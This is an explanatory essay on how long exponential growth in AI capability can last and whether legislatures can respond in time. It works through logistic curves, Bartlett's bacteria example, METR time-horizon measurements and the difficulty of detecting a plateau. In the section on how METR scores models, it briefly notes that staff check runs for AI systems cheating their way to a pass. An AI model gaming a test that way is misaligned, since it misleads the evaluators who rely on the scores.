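# How Long Exponential Growth in AI Capability Can Last, and Whether It Outpaces Institutions

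## The argument and the arithmetic behind it

Since about 2019, the best artificial intelligence (AI) systems have improved roughly exponentially: on several measures, their capability has multiplied by about the same factor in each equal period. *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026), an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a US think tank, gives a doubling time of five to seven months for one widely watched measure, the length of task a system can complete. No growth of this kind lasts forever, but people disagree about how far it will go before it slows and whether legislatures, regulators and courts can respond in the meantime.

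Some people find it reassuring that exponential growth must end. In *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, Christoph Hartmann (2023) compares AI to bacteria, which multiply exponentially until they reach the side of the petri dish. He argues that AI will "quite soon" run into limits in compute (the amount of calculation used to train or run a system), algorithms, data, the pace of scientific discovery, and how far anyone can predict the world. Growth will then follow an S-shaped curve, and people will have more time to adapt.

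The other camp accepts the premise but denies that much about the next few years follows from it. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (May 2026), grants that "all exponentials eventually become sigmoids" (S-curves) is "technically true", but objects that the curve need not bend just when someone is looking for it. In an epidemic, a forecaster who knows how fast the disease spreads and how many people can catch it can estimate where the curve will flatten. Nobody knows the equivalent of that second number for AI. The airspeed record is a closer parallel. Three or four generations of engine each reached a limit, and each time engineers moved on to the next, until the record stuck at about 3,500 km/h.

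### Exponential and logistic growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by a constant factor in each equal period. Its doubling time, d, is the time it takes to double. If capability stands at h0 today, then after a time t it stands at

h(t) = h0 · 2^(t/d)

With a doubling time of six months, capability is four times today's level after one year, 64 times after three years and 1,024 times after five. For growth stated as a yearly percentage P, the physicist Albert Bartlett (1978), in *Forgotten Fundamentals of the Energy Crisis*, gives a handy conversion: the doubling time is about 70/P years, so a quantity growing 7% a year doubles in ten. (The conversion works for modest percentages; it goes badly wrong for anything that doubles within a year.)

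Underneath the formula lies an assumption, that growth per unit of time is proportional to the amount already there. In symbols, dh/dt = r·h, where the rate r equals ln 2 divided by d. In the nineteenth century the Belgian mathematician Pierre Verhulst added a brake to this equation. Strang and Herman, in *The Logistic Equation*, a textbook chapter, write it as

dh/dt = r·h·(1 − h/K)

where K is the ceiling, which biologists call the carrying capacity. The solution is the logistic curve:

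h(t) = K / (1 + ((K − h0)/h0) · 2^(−t/d))

Here d is the doubling time at the start, when the ceiling has almost no effect on growth. When capability is at 1% of the ceiling, the term in brackets in Verhulst's equation is 0.99, so the proportional growth rate is 99% of what it would be with no ceiling. At 10% of the ceiling, it is still 90%. The amount added per unit of time is greatest at the inflection point, when h reaches K/2. After that, each period adds less than the one before, until the curve flattens, or saturates, just under K.

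Strang and Herman use deer in Kentucky as an example. A herd with plenty of food and no predators doubles every three years. Kentucky had an estimated 900,000 deer in 2004 and, by their figures, room for 1,072,764. An exponential forecast gives 1.8 million deer three years later, while the logistic formula gives 978,830. This close to the limit, the choice of curve makes a large difference. If the state had started with 10,000 deer, the exponential would give 20,000 after three years and the logistic 19,815, a difference of less than 1%, which is too small for a deer census to detect.

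### The argument in steps

The best-known statement of the worry that AI will outpace institutions is *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) by Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Amodei uses a scene from *The Lord of the Rings* in which two hobbits try to rouse Treebeard, a wise but slow tree who needs a full day just to say hello to another tree, while an army cuts down his forest. Amodei writes that four years ago AI models could hardly produce a coherent line of code, and that they now write most of the software at the leading AI firms. Congress can take several years to act, and in that time, he says, AI can go from "an amusing toy" to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

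He asks rather little of the trend. Growth has to continue for "only a year or two longer", so a reader who expects it to flatten in 2030 can accept the whole argument. His ground for expecting even that much is the record of scaling laws, fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size, data and training compute, which he credits with more than a decade of evidence. The formulas concern error, though, and it takes a further inference to get from lower error to a datacenter full of geniuses. Amodei also runs a company whose value rises with the belief that its models will soon be that powerful, and which has a stake in how any rules turn out. The premises therefore have to stand without his authority. Without the trees, they come to this:

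1. Growth in AI capability will saturate at some point.
2. Nobody knows when.
3. Until it does, capability multiplies by 2^(L/d) during an institutional lag L. The lag is the time from the first clear sign of a problem to a working response by a legislature, regulator, court, company or treaty body.
4. If AI crosses a critical threshold within that lag, the response comes too late. A critical threshold is a level of capability at which a particular serious consequence becomes possible, such as an amateur being able to make a biological weapon.

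The factor in the third step depends heavily on both numbers in the exponent. For a few illustrative values of each, capability multiplies as follows:

| Doubling time | Lag of 1 year | Lag of 3 years | Lag of 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 8 | 512 | 32,768 |
| 6 months | 4 | 64 | 1,024 |
| 1 year | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| 2 years | 1.4 | 2.8 | 5.7 |

If AI capability doubles every two years, a legislature that takes five years to act faces systems about six times as capable as the ones that prompted it to act. That makes its job harder, but legislatures have coped with worse. If the doubling time is four months, the systems are more than thirty thousand times as capable, and a law drafted for the old ones may be useless for the new ones. Halving the legislature's delay reduces this growth factor as much as doubling the doubling time does. Either change replaces the factor with its square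 root, so 64 becomes 8.

Institutions could start legislating long before a danger is near, without waiting for a clear sign, but Amodei gives a persuasive account of how early laws can go wrong. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, Anthropic could see that AI might one day help someone build biological weapons, but not what form the risk would take or how best to test for it. A law written then might have imposed pointless requirements and missed the real dangers. He reports that Anthropic's own voluntary safety rules had this problem several times, and a company can amend its own rules far more easily than Congress can amend a statute. This is an example of the Collingridge dilemma, in which the effects of a technology are often hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily. Amodei also concedes that governments often move slowly for good reasons, since they hold grave powers. Some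 of the lag, then, is time needed to get the law right, and an institution that simply hurried would write bad rules.

The argument is conditional and includes no forecast that growth will continue or claim about where any threshold lies. Someone who rejects the conclusion has to dispute the doubling time, the lag, or the distance to the threshold, or object that "64 times as capable" has no definite meaning. Whether it does depends on what the scale measures.

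### Whether, when and at what level

The remark that AI progress "can't go on forever" conflates three questions: whether growth will stop, when, and at what level of capability.

There is little dispute that the growth will eventually level off. In *We are near the end of the exponential* (February 2026), an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei said his company's revenue had grown about tenfold a year, from $100 million in 2023 to $1 billion in 2024 and $9–10 billion in 2025, but that the curve obviously could not continue forever because "the GDP is only so large". Four more years at that pace would bring the company's revenue to around $100 trillion, roughly the output of the whole world. (The "end of the exponential" in the title seems to mean the point at which models match the best human experts; he was not predicting a plateau.) The first step of the argument already says that growth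 will saturate, so pointing this out does not count against the conclusion.

The date matters because a legislature that needs several years to act cannot respond in time to something one or two years away, but with ten years it can pass a law and replace it with a better one if it fails. Patel suggested to Amodei that someone else could look at the same progress and expect a human-like agent by 2035. Amodei gave 90% odds that his "country of geniuses" would arrive within ten years, and he expected AI to write software from start to finish in one or two.

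The level matters too, and here the logistic formula gives a result that neither camp usually mentions. Suppose a critical threshold sits at level c, the ceiling is at K, and today's level is far below both. A logistic curve reaches c later than an unbroken exponential does, by

log2(K / (K − c)) doublings

If the ceiling is ten times the threshold, the S-shape delays the crossing by only 0.15 of a doubling. If the ceiling is twice the threshold, the delay is one doubling, and if the threshold is at 90% of the ceiling, the delay is 3.3 doublings. If the ceiling is below the threshold, the crossing never happens. An S-curve therefore protects institutions only if its ceiling is below the threshold or not far above it.

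Hartmann answers this by arguing for a specific level. He writes that a limit reached only after AI has used up the resources of the universe would come "a bit too late for us", and he expects AI to slow down at about the extent of human knowledge, "give or take a magnitude". Models learn from what people have written down, he argues, and to go further they must discover new things through physical experiments, which are slow however clever the experimenter is. This is a much better argument than the slogan. In a reply beneath the essay, Thomas Larsen agreed that growth would look like a sigmoid but disagreed about where it would level off. He argued that more efficient methods must be possible, because people learn from far less data than language models do. He also thought human brains were a poor guide to the limits of intelligence, because neurons fire at most about a hundred times a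 second and the birth canal limits the size of the skull. Hartmann answered that evolution had, in effect, trained the brain in advance, which weakens the comparison between people and language models.

Hartmann seems to have been wrong about the date. He wrote in May 2023 that the limits were close, but three years later FAI still reported a doubling time of months. The ceiling he proposes, "our level of knowledge", is harder to check because it has no unit. Even with that ceiling, he expects that people will have to change their laws and regulate the use of AI.

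While the doubling time stays constant, the level at which AI capability stops growing determines the date when it stops. A ceiling 1,000 times today's level, for example, would be reached in about ten doublings. If the doubling time changes, the level alone no longer determines the date. Capability could grow slowly towards a dangerous level over forty years without reaching a ceiling, and the law would still have plenty of time to adapt.

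### Bacteria in a bottle

Bartlett's lecture *Arithmetic, Population and Energy* is the classic treatment of how much a higher ceiling changes the date when exponential growth reaches it. He gave the lecture more than 1,700 times from 1969 onwards, and its most famous example also appears in his 1978 paper on the energy crisis.

In Bartlett's example, a bacterium goes into a bottle at 11:00, the population doubles every minute, and the bottle is full at noon. It is half full at 11:59 and only 3% full at 11:55. Bartlett asks whether an average bacterium at 11:55, with 97% of the bottle still open, would notice a problem. He was thinking of a letter to a newspaper in Boulder, Colorado, that dismissed worries about population growth because the valley had 15 times as much open land as developed land. By that ratio, one-sixteenth of the land was developed, which is how full the bottle is at 11:56,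 four doublings before it runs out of space.

At 11:58 the bacteria start looking for more room, and by 11:59 they have found three empty bottles. The first bottle fills at noon, the second at 12:01, and the third and fourth together at 12:02, so quadrupling the space gives them only two more minutes of growth.

The general rule follows in two lines. Growing from h0 to a ceiling K takes d · log2(K/h0). Raise the ceiling to m·K, and it takes d · log2(m·K/h0), which is longer by d · log2(m). So a ceiling m times higher delays saturation by log2(m) doublings, whatever the starting point:

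| Ceiling higher by a factor of | Delay in doublings | Delay if capability doubles every 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 6 months |
| 4 | 2 | 1 year |
| 10 | 3.3 | 1.7 years |
| 100 | 6.6 | 3.3 years |
| 1,000 | 10 | 5 years |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 10 years |

The bacteria model is crude because growth stops abruptly at the glass, but the same rule holds for a smooth logistic curve. The curve's inflection point comes at d · log2(K/h0 − 1), where d is the doubling time, K is the ceiling and h0 is today's level. As long as h0 is far below K, multiplying K by m delays the inflection point by the same log2(m) doublings.

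The same rule very nearly holds for a stock that growth uses up, such as oil or training data. Bartlett gives the time until a stock R runs out as (1/k) · ln(k·R/r0 + 1), where r0 is the present yearly use and k is its growth rate. If use doubles every year, a stock that would last 100 years at today's rate runs out in 6.1 years. A stock a hundred times larger, enough for 10,000 years at today's rate, runs out in 12.8 years, a gain of 6.6 years, or 6.6 doublings. In general, making a stock m times larger adds at most log2(m) doublings.

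Bartlett aimed this rule at people who hoped that new oil fields would solve the energy crisis. It also applies to forecasters who expect AI to run out of compute or data. If the supply is a hundred times larger than a forecaster thinks, growth lasts only 6.6 doublings longer. At six months per doubling, though, that is 3.3 years, comparable to the several years that Congress may need to pass a law, and capability ends up a hundred times higher than the forecaster allowed for. The same logarithm applies to thresholds. If a critic thinks that Amodei's country of geniuses requires ten times more capability than he assumes, that delays it by 3.3 doublings, or well under two years at the same pace. Hartmann's "give or take a magnitude" also amounts to 3.3 doublings in either direction.

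Stephen Toback applies the example directly to AI in *The AI Bottle* (April 2026), suggesting that it may be 11:55, when the bottle looks empty but the world is a few doublings away from saturation. The bacteria face disaster when the bottle is full, but the argument about institutions concerns the level of AI capability at which they can no longer cope. Growth could stop before reaching that level, which would avert the disaster. Toback treats the full bottle and "total economic and cognitive displacement" as one event, which assumes that the ceiling is at least as high as that level. Bartlett also knew the size of his bottle and counted back from noon. Without knowing the size, no one can say that the bottle is 3% full. An observer inside could not tell 11:40 from 11:58, because at both times the population has just doubled in a minute, as it did in every minute before.

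## How AI capability is measured and how fast it has grown

The formulas above describe capability doubling but don't specify a unit for it. The most influential unit, hours of human work, comes from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR rated each AI system by its 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that they predict the system will complete half the time. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, has a horizon of about four minutes, roughly the time a person needs to look up a fact on the web. By early 2026, the estimate for the best model ranged from about two-thirds of a working day to more than a working week.

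### From timed tasks to a doubling time

METR first times people on a set of tasks. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), the version behind most of the published figures, has 228 tasks, which take a person anywhere from a second to more than 20 hours. Most come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can mark each answer as a pass or a fail. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the people it times are professionals with about five years' experience on average, who try to finish as fast as they can. A task's length, t, is the geometric mean of the successful times. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, by the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), reports that METR had no valid timing for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

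Next, the AI system attempts every task several times, usually six to eight, with the same instructions and a set of software tools. METR's staff look through the runs for cases where the system cheated its way to a pass. They then fit a curve that gives the system's chance of success on a task of length t:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The fit finds the values of h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely, with less weight on each task that has many near-twins in the suite. When t equals h, the formula gives one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Solving for t gives the horizon at any other success rate p:

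t = h · (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

The 80% horizon is h · (1/4)^(1/β), which can be far below h. In early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours but an 80% horizon of just over one hour, which implies a slope β of about 0.6. The 80% figure is a weak check on the 50% figure because both come from the same two fitted numbers. Improvement on very hard tasks can even lower a model's 80% horizon, as Thomas Kwa wrote in a note for METR (2026).

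In the last step METR takes the models that set a record when they came out and fits a straight line to the logarithms of their horizons:

log2 h = a + D/d

Here D is the release date, a is a constant and d is the doubling time. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the horizon estimates don't use release dates. The method could just as easily have produced a flat or jagged line, so the steady doubling is a finding about the models.

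A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours; AI systems usually finish them several times faster. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of about that length, and success on individual tasks varies widely. When GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 model, had an estimated horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, it always passed about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human time is that of a capable newcomer, such as a freelance contractor, and someone who already knew the project would be quicker. METR adds up time only when the work forms a single connected task, so it counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

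### Estimates of the doubling time

For models released from 2019 to 2025, METR found a doubling time of 196 days. For models released since 2023, measured on the tasks of Time Horizon 1.1, it found 131 days. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, brought out a new suite, TH2, with longer tasks, on which the doubling time is about 3.6 months. The differences look modest until they go into an exponent:

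| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Growth over a lag of three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models from 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 48 times |
| Models since 2023, Time Horizon 1.1 | 131 days | 7 times | 330 times |
| TH2, November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10 times | 1,000 times |

(Many writers give the first yearly factor as 3.3, because METR rounds 196 days to seven months.)

The newest doubling time in the table, 3.6 months or about 110 days, falls within the 95% interval of the previous estimate (131 days, with an interval of 107 to 161), so the table doesn't clearly show a steady acceleration. Part of the change also comes from the tasks. On METR's older suite of 170 tasks, models since 2023 had a doubling time of 165 days. The new suite shortened that by a fifth, mainly because it lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%,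 even though the models were the same and the tasks only somewhat different. METR considers the new suite an improvement but says that it probably follows a slightly different underlying trend.

The estimated growth rate also depends on the starting year. With only models since 2024, the doubling time on the newer suite drops to 89 days, or about 17-fold growth a year. That estimate rests on few record-setting models, and METR gives no confidence interval for it.

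Forecasters close to the data have still tended to guess too low. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would be below 15 hours. The record was then about five hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 came out soon afterwards with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, only two and a half months after the model that had set the previous record. Cotra did not take the 12-hour estimate literally, with good reason.

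### Running out of hard tasks

To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and its suite has few of those left. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take eight hours or more, METR had timed people on just five of those, and no task is longer than 30 hours. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. For Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released later in the spring, METR gave a horizon of at least 16 hours and an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five tasks in the suite take 16 hours or more. The top of the Mythos Preview interval is 2.7 doublings above the bottom, which is almost a year of growth at 131 days per doubling. When METR added the model to its chart in May 2026, it added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

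A benchmark is saturated when AI models score so close to its maximum that it can no longer measure improvement. Scores then level off whether or not AI itself is still improving.

With so few failures on the longest tasks, the result depends heavily on statistical choices that used to matter little. Alexander Barry examined these choices in a note for METR (2026). When he changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. This happened because the logistic curve can only accommodate occasional failures on trivial tasks by sloping more gently, which moves the estimated 50% point towards longer tasks. Using other reasonable curves lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 35%. Leaving out the tasks that METR has published cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours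 11 minutes, almost entirely because the model had done very well on a handful of machine-learning problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those problems.

The human times are noisy too. Barry's analysis suggests that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest recorded times are probably shorter than they look, since a slow attempt can put a task at the top of the list. Barry's rough correction would lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, though he could not rule out any reduction between zero and 60%.

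*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, published under the pseudonym ErnestScribbler at the end of November 2026, tests how this uncertainty affects the trend. The doubling time changed by less than 10% across several ways of handling the human times, but the horizons changed much more. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%, whereas Barry's correction lowered them. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

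A constant error in the horizons does not change the growth rate. If every horizon is too long by the same factor k, then log2 h is too large by log2 k for every model, which shifts the trend line but leaves its slope the same. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so if horizons double every 131 days, the error changes the date at which AI reaches a given horizon by about five months. The slope changes only if the error grows or shrinks with task length. ErnestScribbler raises one such possibility, which the public data cannot confirm or rule out, that METR gave its harder tasks to stronger experts. In that case, the long tasks would have taken an average professional longer than their labeled times, recent models' horizons would be underestimated, and the true doubling time would be shorter.

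Errors in timing the tasks therefore have little effect on the doubling time. The choice of tasks has a larger effect, changing it by a fifth when METR switched task suites.

### When ten times longer is not ten times harder

METR's curve assumes that difficulty for an AI system rises in proportion to the logarithm of human time, so that each doubling of length makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on 26 AI systems and the 228 tasks. They replaced the logarithm with a flexible function f, the same for all systems, which can rise steeply in some places and gently in others:

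log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · f(log2 t)

Each system has its own ability, α, and the data determine the shape of f. It was close to a straight line over most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, meaning that half-hour tasks were hardly harder for the AI systems than two-minute ones. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart.

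To test whether the new curve predicts better or is just more flexible, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly fitted it to four-fifths of the task families and predicted results on the rest. The new model did better than a version of METR's own on all 12 accuracy measures, although for most individual systems the difference was too small to be sure of. The gains came mainly from GPT-4-era systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest systems, the old and new curves nearly coincide. The correction therefore mostly affects results for 2023 and 2024, and Nguyen and Fithian say explicitly that they do not challenge the exponential growth.

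Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why difficulty should keep rising in a straight line for tasks longer than a day, which complicates the newest estimate. If f flattens again in that range, a small gain in ability would double the horizon several times. If f steepens, the horizon would seem to stall while the models kept improving. TH2 extends into this range. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review, reports that the new tasks are far longer and more open-ended, and that models remain weaker on those that require judgment. A doubling time of 3.6 months on such tasks could reflect faster progress, a flat stretch of f, or both. METR could tell these apart by fitting f to the new tasks as Nguyen and Fithian did for the old ones.

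Outside software, the time a task takes people may not predict whether an AI system will succeed at it. METR found only a weak link when it tried its method on video-understanding tasks, and a time horizon is meaningless without that link. The method gave usable results on a large collection of maths puzzles, but *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) treats its horizons as summaries of that one benchmark, dependent on the people chosen for comparison and the kind of problem. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

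### A straight line and an exponential from the same data

The research group Epoch AI publishes the main alternative to the time horizon, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It combines many benchmarks into one score using item response theory, a statistical method used in many standardised exams. The method assigns each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty b, and estimates both at once from which questions each model answered correctly. In the common two-parameter version, the chance of a correct answer depends on a · (θ − b), where a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones.

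METR's formula has the same structure. Taking the logarithm of the odds of success gives

log(p / (1 − p)) = β · (log h − log t)

Here log h takes the place of ability and log t the place of difficulty. METR reports h, whereas an index like the ECI behaves like log h. If ability rises by the same number of points every month, the index rises in a straight line, while the horizon h, which is the exponential of ability, doubles at regular intervals. The same models and test results therefore look like steady progress when plotted on the index and explosive growth when plotted as horizons.

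Nguyen and Fithian plotted their ability scores, which come from an additive scale, against the logarithms of METR's horizons and found an almost perfect straight line (R² = 0.996). *BRIDGE* (2026) uses the same relation in reverse to predict how long people would need for tasks that nobody has timed. It estimates the difficulty of tasks from the models' results, then matches difficulty to the logarithm of human time on METR's tasks.

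Neither scale has a stronger claim to measure capability itself. The ECI's zero and unit are conventions, like those of the Celsius scale. Epoch AI made its companion index for mathematics comparable with the ECI by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score at 130 and GPT-5's at 150. This doesn't make GPT-5 "15% better", just as a day at 23 degrees isn't 15% hotter than one at 20. Hours do have a true zero, but they measure the length of tasks. In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (August 2026), Gregory Lewis argues that saying AI is "improving exponentially" or "hitting the wall" requires a scale on which each unit always represents the same amount of improvement, and that no such scale exists for capability. A small gain on a benchmark may reflect a large gain in what the system can do, or the reverse.

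Lewis is right about the adverb, and his objection rules out phrases like "64 times as capable". But it weakens the argument about institutions less than it might seem to, because relabelling a scale does not change any dates. If the horizon passes 100 hours on a certain day, its logarithm passes log 100 on the same day, and any other score that puts the models in the same order passes its corresponding value that day too. Someone who wants to know whether AI will cross a critical threshold before a law takes effect needs to place that threshold on the scale and forecast when the models will reach it.

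### Whether progress has sped up

Whether progress counts as accelerating also depends on the scale. A time horizon that doubles regularly gains more hours each month than it did the month before, but its logarithm rises in a straight line. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) therefore put each metric on a scale where past progress had looked roughly straight. It used the ECI unchanged, the logarithm of METR's horizons, and two indices of its own, one for mathematics and one built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Acceleration then means growth faster than a straight line on the ECI, and faster than exponential for the horizon in hours.

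Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each series. The slowest was a single straight line. Another used two lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in many written steps before they answer, and one for all other models. The fastest was a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. Because a flexible curve can always fit past data closely, the researchers judged each curve on data it had not seen. They fitted the curves to results up to a cutoff date, measured the error over the following six months, then moved the cutoff forward by one model and repeated the test. They also removed single observations to check whether a different curve then predicted best.

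Progress since 2023 had sped up on three of the four measures. The two-line description, in which reasoning models brought a one-time jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models, fit best overall. On WeirdML, a single straight line fit best. This may be because the benchmark allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. Epoch AI also had only a year of WeirdML results from before the reasoning models, too little to detect a change with much confidence.

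This would explain why METR's estimates give shorter doubling times for later starting dates. If progress sped up around 2024, an average over 2019–2025 mixes a slow period with a fast one, and the 196-day figure understates the recent pace. However, a single speed-up doesn't imply continuous acceleration, because growth may then settle at a new constant rate. Several of the curves that bend upwards did nearly as well as the two lines, so Epoch AI declined to name a precise growth rate. Jonas Moss found in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that four trends that imply very different futures fit METR's data equally well.

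The three measures that sped up also share a bias. They consist mainly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, which makes them ideal for reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for success. Progress elsewhere may have been slower. Some newer evidence suggests a faster pace on the ECI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes a METR study in which Anthropic's models have improved on the ECI about twice as fast since October 2025 as before.

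### "A thousand times more capable"

Writers often turn the doubling time of METR's time horizon into a claim about capability. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) starts from a seven-month doubling time and concludes that AI systems are becoming "over three times more capable each year" and will be more than 1,000 times as capable within six years. The arithmetic is correct, because six years contain a little over ten doublings. The paper adds that the trend may not carry over to real-world tasks. But even on METR's own tasks, a horizon 1,000 times longer does not imply a system 1,000 times more capable.

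METR's curve can be used to test it. Lengthening the horizon by a factor n multiplies the odds of success on any given task by n^β. With a slope of 0.6, about that of Opus 4.6, a thousandfold longer horizon multiplies the odds by 63. Suppose the old system had a horizon of one hour. The two systems then compare as follows, if the slope stays the same and the curve still holds for very long tasks:

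| Length of task | Success with a 1-hour horizon | Success with a 1,000-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 92% | 99.9% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 98% |
| 1,000 hours | 1.6% | 50% |

The new system succeeds about twice as often as the old one on one-hour tasks and about 30 times as often on 1,000-hour tasks. On one-minute tasks the success rate barely changes, but failures are nearly 60 times rarer, which could matter a great deal to someone who runs the system a million times a day. The improvement is not 1,000-fold on any of these measures, and no single number can summarize them all.

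The same caution applies to the growth factors in the argument about institutional lag. On METR's scale, they describe growth in the length of the projects that a system can complete half the time. If that length starts at 16 hours and doubles every 196 days, it would reach about 770 hours after a three-year lag, or less than five months of full-time work. With a doubling time of 131 days, it would reach about 5,300 hours, more than two and a half years of work, and with 3.6 months, about 16,000 hours, or eight years. These figures are more useful to a legislator than a multiple of capability because a threshold can be stated in the same terms. For example, it could be the months of skilled work an amateur would need done to obtain a dangerous weapon, provided that the work resembles the tasks METR measures.

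## Whether the data can reveal a coming plateau

These projections assume that the horizon keeps doubling for three more years. If there were a ceiling just above today's models, the measurements should eventually show it, because growth on a logistic curve slows before it stops. But the slowdown becomes visible only after much of the growth has happened.

Suppose the best AI system has a 50% time horizon of one hour, and the horizon starts out doubling every four months. The curve might level off at 100 hours or at 10,000. The horizon, in hours, would then be:

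| Months from now | Ceiling of 100 hours | Ceiling of 10,000 hours | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 7.5 | 8.0 | 8 |
| 24 | 39 | 64 | 64 |
| 36 | 84 | 487 | 512 |
| 48 | 98 | 2,906 | 4,096 |

After a year, a hundredfold difference in the ceiling changes the horizon by half an hour, or 7%. METR puts the usual error in its estimates at about a factor of two in each direction, and more for recent models. It gave Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, but Thomas Kwa, who wrote METR's note on these limits, still thinks it makes little sense to care whether a new model beats the old record by 10% or 20%.

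Corrections to the method can also be larger than the 7% gap. In March 2026, METR fixed a mistake in how it fitted its success curves. The fix lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and older models' by less. An error that affects recent and older models differently changes the shape of the trend as well as its height, and forecasters have to rely on the shape to detect a coming plateau.

After two years the horizons under the two ceilings differ by a factor of 1.6, still within the error of a single estimate. After three years they are easy to tell apart, but by then a system with the lower ceiling has already reached 84% of it. This pattern holds for any logistic curve. If an exponential and a logistic start at the same level h0 with the same doubling time d, then

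exponential / logistic = 1 + (h0 · 2^(t/d) − h0) / K

The ratio stays close to 1 while the horizon is far below the ceiling K, and reaches about 2 at the inflection point. If measurements are accurate only to within a factor of two, a single measurement can't reveal the ceiling until the horizon is about half of K.

Working backwards from a reading to the ceiling shows how fragile the inference is. If g is the factor by which unbroken growth would have multiplied the starting level, a reading of h implies

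K = h · (g − 1) / (g − h/h0)

After 12 months g is 8, and the true reading of 7.48 hours gives a ceiling of 100 hours. A reading 5% too low gives 55 hours, and one 5% too high gives about 370. A reading 7% too high would match growth with no ceiling. The estimate is this sensitive because the denominator is a small difference between two nearly equal numbers, and it would be even if the forecaster knew the starting level and the doubling time exactly. Having more models helps because independent errors partly cancel, but METR's errors aren't independent. All the models attempt the same tasks, so one task whose length was measured badly can shift several estimates in the same direction.

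### How much of the curve a forecaster needs to see

Theodore Modis and Alain Debecker generated data from logistic curves, added random errors, and made about 35,000 fits to see how uncertain the results were. *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (Modis, 1994) gives the rule of thumb that if the data cover at least half of the curve's range and each point is accurate to better than 10%, the estimated ceiling will be within 20% of the true one with 90% confidence.

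METR's horizons are nowhere near accurate to 10%. No one can check whether they cover half the range without knowing the ceiling, which is what the forecaster wants to find. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, also mentions a stricter view that no estimate of the ceiling made before the midpoint is trustworthy.

The errors also tend to put the ceiling too low. By 2007, Modis had spent 22 years fitting S-curves to historical data, 15,000 to 20,000 of them by his own count. In *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (2007), he warns that fitting programs make the curve flatten as early and as low as their constraints allow, and that noisy data make this worse. To compensate, he fits each series several times with different weights on the data points and keeps the highest reasonable ceiling. Even so, his forecast for the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten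 years later.

Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, explain why early data contain so little information about the ceiling. They write growth as

dh/dt = r · H(h) · h

where H is a damping term that starts at 1 and falls to 0 at the ceiling. Early data are good for estimating r, but the ceiling depends on how H behaves at levels that nobody has observed yet. In Verhulst's equation H is the straight line 1 − h/K, so its slope near the start determines where it ends, and three perfectly accurate measurements would be enough to find the ceiling.

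Real damping need not follow a straight line. Sandberg and colleagues give the example H = min(1, 2 − 2h/K), for which growth is exactly exponential up to half the ceiling and only then slows. Up to 50 hours, no number of perfect measurements could distinguish a ceiling of 100 hours from one of 10,000. Fitting a logistic formula would still produce a definite answer, but that answer would come from the choice of formula rather than the data.

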